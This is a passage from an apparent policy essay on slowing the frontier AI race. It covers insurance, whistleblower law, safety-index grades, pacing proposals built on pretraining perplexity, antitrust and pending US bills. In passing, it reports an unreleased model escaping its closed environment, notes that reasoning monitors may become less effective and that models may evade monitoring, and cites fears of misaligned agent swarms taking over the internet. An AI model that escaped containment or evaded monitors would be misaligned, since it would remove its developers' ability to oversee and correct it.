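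This plan needs liability rules that make developers pay for harm. The article favours no-fault liability, under which victims needn't prove that the company was careless, or rules that direct all claims to one party. Insurers would also struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. If an insurer underestimated the risk and set premiums too low, developers would have less financial reason to be careful. An insurer owned by rival developers might be lenient with all of them. No insurer could easily pay $500 billion, so premiums wouldn't reflect some of the harm.

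Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows. He discloses the job and says the company didn't fund the research. His proposal for a single insurer owned by developers is a little more credible because it might not suit an existing insurance firm.

### Who may blow the whistle, and about what

Evaluators and insurers rely on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI's contracts once kept former staff quiet, which shows why employees may need legal protection. The main laws and proposals differ considerably in whom they protect.

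| | Who it covers | Which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
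| EU Whistleblower Directive, which applies to the AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer or an authority, and the public in some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager |

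SB 53 protects covered employees who warn about a danger, even when nobody has broken a law. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. But the law defines covered employees so narrowly that it leaves out most of a company's staff. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably wouldn't have qualified. California's older whistleblower law protects employees generally, but only when they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

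Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill is designed to protect people who go to the press, so the two dozen people who told Axios about unreleased models took a risk that these rules wouldn't remove. The EU directive does protect public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. However, it protects reports of unlawful conduct, and a company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. It may also be little help to an engineer in San Francisco fired by an American employer.

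The federal bill would fill several of these gaps by covering the whole workforce and dangers that are not illegal. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up these rights. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Legal protection reduces the harm to a whistleblower's career but doesn't eliminate it. A court can order back pay, but it can't easily make a rival company hire a known critic. Protection also depends on how the company behaves in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but finds that the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

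### Turning safety into a contest for rank

The same index tries to use status rivalry for a good purpose. If journalists, customers and recruits pay attention to a safety ranking, a company gains prestige by being careful as well as by being first. The institute gathers public evidence and sends the companies a survey. Seven experts then grade nine companies in six areas that contain 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

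| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
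| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D- |

The institute grades companies against fixed standards, so all nine could earn an A, but only one can come first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, among other changes. The index can't show whether the ranking prompted these changes.

Small changes in a letter grade mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the six areas count equally, one reviewer could have raised the score to about 2.3 by grading OpenAI one full letter higher in one area. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh reviewer kept OpenAI below a C+. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and the institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Neither fact shows that the grades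 are wrong, but publishing each reviewer's grades would let readers check.

A company can also raise its grade without making any model safer. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and many of the index's recommendations are requests for documents, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Assuming equal weights again, if xAI improved its information sharing from a D to a B and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.98, enough to turn its F into a D-. The documents would have some value, because they could help outsiders catch the company breaking its commitments. But a company may earn much the same credit for a framework its managers ignore as for one they follow, at least until someone discovers the problem.

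Promises create a similar problem. The index advises Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the commitment to pause. Anthropic could please the reviewers by restoring the old wording, including its escape clause, without planning to change its behavior. Companies could also train their models to do well on the index's particular safety tests. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

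The index would be harder to game if it gave more weight to actions a company has reason to avoid, such as delaying a profitable release or letting an outside team finish an awkward investigation. Evidence of such actions takes time to appear. The July edition stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it missed the break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' responses to it.

### Where each check is likely to fail

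| Check | Stake it changes | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom a public body assigns and pays | The auditor no longer gains from pleasing the company | Too few qualified auditors, and no agreed measure of danger |
| Embedded evaluators | The company risks exposure if its public claims differ from its private data | It withholds the key evidence or ends their access |
| Liability | The company pays for harm to outsiders | The harm exceeds everything the company owns |
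| Compulsory insurance | Careless companies pay higher premiums | The insurer can't judge the risk or charges too little |
| Whistleblower law | Employees lose less by reporting a danger | The person who knows, or the place they take it, falls outside the law |
| Public ratings | Caution brings prestige | Companies improve their paperwork instead of their models |

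## Reducing the pressure to race through agreements and common rules

A company that submits to audits, insurance and ratings can still lose customers to a rival that avoids them. In the autumn of 2026, several frontier companies therefore discussed slowing down together, which they call "pacing".

### What one company can achieve alone

OpenAI slowed down first. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

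That cost may have been smaller than it sounds, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan.

Dario Amodei called for slower development in mid-September, and his rivals Altman and Elon Musk welcomed his plan, but it is less clear that they held back. Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models by November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on data that Anthropic published, describes unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last of them markedly more capable than the company's best public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November. Both companies might have moved even faster without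 the pause.

In Gan's race model, one company's caution achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. One company's commitment to slow down is more likely to slow its rivals if they are racing mainly out of fear, can quickly see that the company has slowed, and know that it can't easily speed up again. The commitment will do little if the company was too far behind to worry them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes another way for one company to influence the rest. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it's plausible for practices that are easy to adopt. A rival is less likely to give up months of progress to attract recruits.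 Amodei also concedes that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### What an agreement needs

Companies that want to slow down together need a measure they all accept, a limit on that measure, a way to check compliance, and a response to violations. Better checking reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose secretly exceeding the limit is worth $2 billion to a company, and the others have a 40% chance of finding out. The penalty has to exceed $5 billion to make cheating unprofitable, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 80%, a penalty of just over $2.5 billion is enough.

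Without a court or regulator to enforce an agreement, the obvious penalty for breaking it is for the other companies to start racing again. This does little to deter a company that already has a lead, and carrying it out brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure and published the company's own results on it. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of options:

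perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means a language model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction underlies most advances in AI, so perplexity could inform shared safety standards. He admits that publishing perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

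GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7). By the time OpenAI's loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), its models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2), but says he doesn't know what they will be.

He proposes that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less effective, and his example of a milestone is a successor to them.

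The milestone matters as much as the limit, because someone has to decide when companies have reached that milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide. A company judging its own progress would have the same stake in a favourable answer as it has when judging its own safety tests.

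### Why loss is a rough guide to danger

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The older GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in OpenAI's figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,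 almost three years apart, though the models improved enormously.

Companies can also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be highly capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a company could worsen its model's score more subtly by changing the training data.

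Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. That admission deserves more weight than the rest of a competitor's criticism because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own training.

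Even an honestly reported loss figure doesn't measure a model's goals or whether anyone can control it. It is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity. If a new model is more confident than the old one, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy has risen enough to match, so a slightly more accurate model can score worse.

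Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be worth having, because it would slow at least one source of progress and companies could add other measures later. But they worry that if researchers keep finding better training methods without using them, a company that breaks the limit, or a thief who steals the methods, could advance very quickly. The delay is worthwhile unless the harm from that later rapid advance outweighs the time gained.

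### Which company each measure might favour

Comparing companies' models by loss per token can be unfair because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, so their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. A rule that stops any company whose loss per token falls below 0.70 would stop only the second.

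Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the figures could be adjusted. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes one such adjustment, which multiplies each model's loss by its token count and converts the total to a common baseline. In the example, both models would then score 0.80.

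The test material is harder to standardize because each company measures loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Until one does, outsiders can follow each company's progress over time but can't rank the companies.

Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions measure the dangers more directly, but several depend on tests that companies design themselves, and Anthropic's capability index is internal. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to check any commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls them the key step for verification and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic already has such evaluators, so requiring them everywhere would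 burden it less than its rivals.

| Part of an agreement | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Loss, ability after training, evasion of monitoring, and the speed-up of AI research |
| Limit | A ceiling until monitoring reaches a milestone | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Verification | No outside verifier named | Embedded external evaluators |
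| Enforcement | An industry standard | Voluntary steps first, then law |

The choice between a ceiling and a speed limit also affects who wins. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on some measure of ability and its rival scores 90. Under a ceiling of 105, the rival can catch up while the leader waits at the limit. If both may improve by only five points a year, the leader can stay ten points ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as currently winning the race. If he was right, a ceiling suits OpenAI and a speed limit suits Anthropic, so each company has proposed the limit that would help it more, though each can also give good safety reasons for its choice.

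Another weakness of a ceiling is that several companies could end up nearly level just below it, so the race would be closest when the ceiling is lifted.

### How competition law gets in the way

Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit output. A joint promise to delay better models could look like an agreement of that kind.

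An agreement among AI companies to delay development or deployment might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Companies that agreed to delay AI because competition makes it unsafe would need to show how their case differs.

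Sharing safety research or developing common tests carries much less legal risk, because neither stops a company from releasing a better product. Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that companies could adopt individually, and doing so would also reduce the risk. But a court can still infer an agreement if rivals exchanged assurances before acting separately.

Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rival companies. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on technology that cleans diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use safety talks to agree on how little testing is enough.

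Government support could take several forms:

- **An official opinion.** The Justice Department can tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. This is quick, but it doesn't bind private parties who might sue.
- **Existing emergency powers.** The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between rivals and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. They would need to show a threat to national defence.
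- **A new exemption.** Congress could protect agreements on pacing. In 1984 it reduced the antitrust risk of joint research, without legalising everything that research partners might do.
- **A direct rule.** If the government sets the limit itself, companies need only obey it and don't have to agree on anything.

A narrow exemption would cover the limit and the evidence needed to check it, but not prices, wages or customers. It should also expire unless Congress renews it, because companies could otherwise keep the protection after the safety reason for it has gone.

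### The bills before Congress

The US government's first joint effort with the companies was voluntary. In late September 2026, six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". A White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

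Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, a considerable change from a June draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

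| Proposal | Distinctive power | Effect on the reward for moving first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Weakest: a company can still go first unless the government blocks its model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Stronger: an unsafe model can't reach the market early |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, puts government evaluators inside companies, and makes developers liable for some harms | Potentially strongest: it can slow the race itself |

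Under the MONITOR Act, the first company to win approval would still get to market first, but skipping tests would be less likely to help it do so. Suppose one company skips its tests and applies in March, while a careful rival applies in May. If the regulator sends the first application back for four months of tests, the careful company takes the lead. This works only if the regulator can recognise inadequate tests. Because the approval is for release, it might do little about a race to build models for internal use.

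The SAFE AI draft deals more directly with that race, but it would let the government limit capability growth without guaranteeing that it did. Most of its measures would also start 18 months after passage, in mid-2028 at the earliest, which would give companies a reason to move as fast as possible before then. Amodei fears that a badly aligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay.

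In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing. Speed limits go well beyond the FRONTIER Act, but a month earlier Hashim had judged Anthropic's own draft bill much weaker than that act. The company's position on the actual bills will be better evidence of what it wants than the principles or the draft.

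None of the three is close to becoming law. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The session ends in January, so little time remains.

### Fewer companies, less computing power or a public project

Governments could also change the race by reducing the number of competitors. A merger removes one rival and lets the combined company share safety staff. OpenAI committed to something similar in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first and would help it instead.

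A merger backfires if it creates a stronger challenger close behind the leader. In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, a leader that was 0.3 ahead took 30% of full precautions. If the second and third companies merged and cut that lead to 0.1, the leader would take only 10%. A merger that leaves a single company avoids this problem, but that company still has too little reason to be careful if outsiders bear most of the harm.

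Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on models' abilities, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But a threshold for each training run may miss important models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A limit on computing power would also favour companies that use it efficiently, possibly including Anthropic.

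A fixed limit on computing power can become only a short delay as methods improve. In a hypothetical example, if the computing power needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that needs four times the permitted amount today would be legal in two years. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers to cap computing power in a way that also restrains AI research, because limits on finished models let better methods accumulate. Larsen and colleagues warn that moving computers from capability research to other work creates a similar risk. A company could move them back and advance suddenly, so this policy backfires if the limit ends abruptly.

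A public project could build powerful AI slowly because it would have no shareholders and no product to launch. It would reduce racing only if it replaced private efforts or if governments restrained them. Otherwise it would add a competitor, and perhaps persuade other countries to start their own projects. Public employees also care about rank and about finishing what they started. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't build one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

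### Rivals abroad, entrenched leaders and delayed benefits

A rule that binds only American companies gives foreign developers time to catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. He wants democratic countries to coordinate before seeking an agreement with China, and he supports limits on exports to China. How much the objection to American-only rules matters depends on how large the American lead is and how easily others can steal the methods behind it. If the lead were nine months, a six-month delay would leave three, which theft could eliminate. Even if companies use fear of China as an excuse, as Jacob Coxon suggested about Anthropic, a delay would still shorten the lead.

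China and the US have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but can't be used to verify a limit on training. Verifying a limit would require inspectors or some other way to check what each country's computers were doing.

Karpf objects to letting the industry, and especially its current leader, set the pace. Amodei says that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but members of a cartel would want the same thing. A limit that applies equally to all companies reduces this worry by letting others catch up, while expensive licences and audits increase it. Governments could pay part of these costs for newcomers, or apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models. They could also prevent the leading companies from writing the test that newcomers must pass.

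Delay also harms the people whom AI might have helped. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay would result in 5 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people. Counting only those deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. It could plausibly do that if companies use the time to improve safeguards, but if the delay only lets a less careful developer catch up, it could result in the 5 million deaths and also make the catastrophe more likely.
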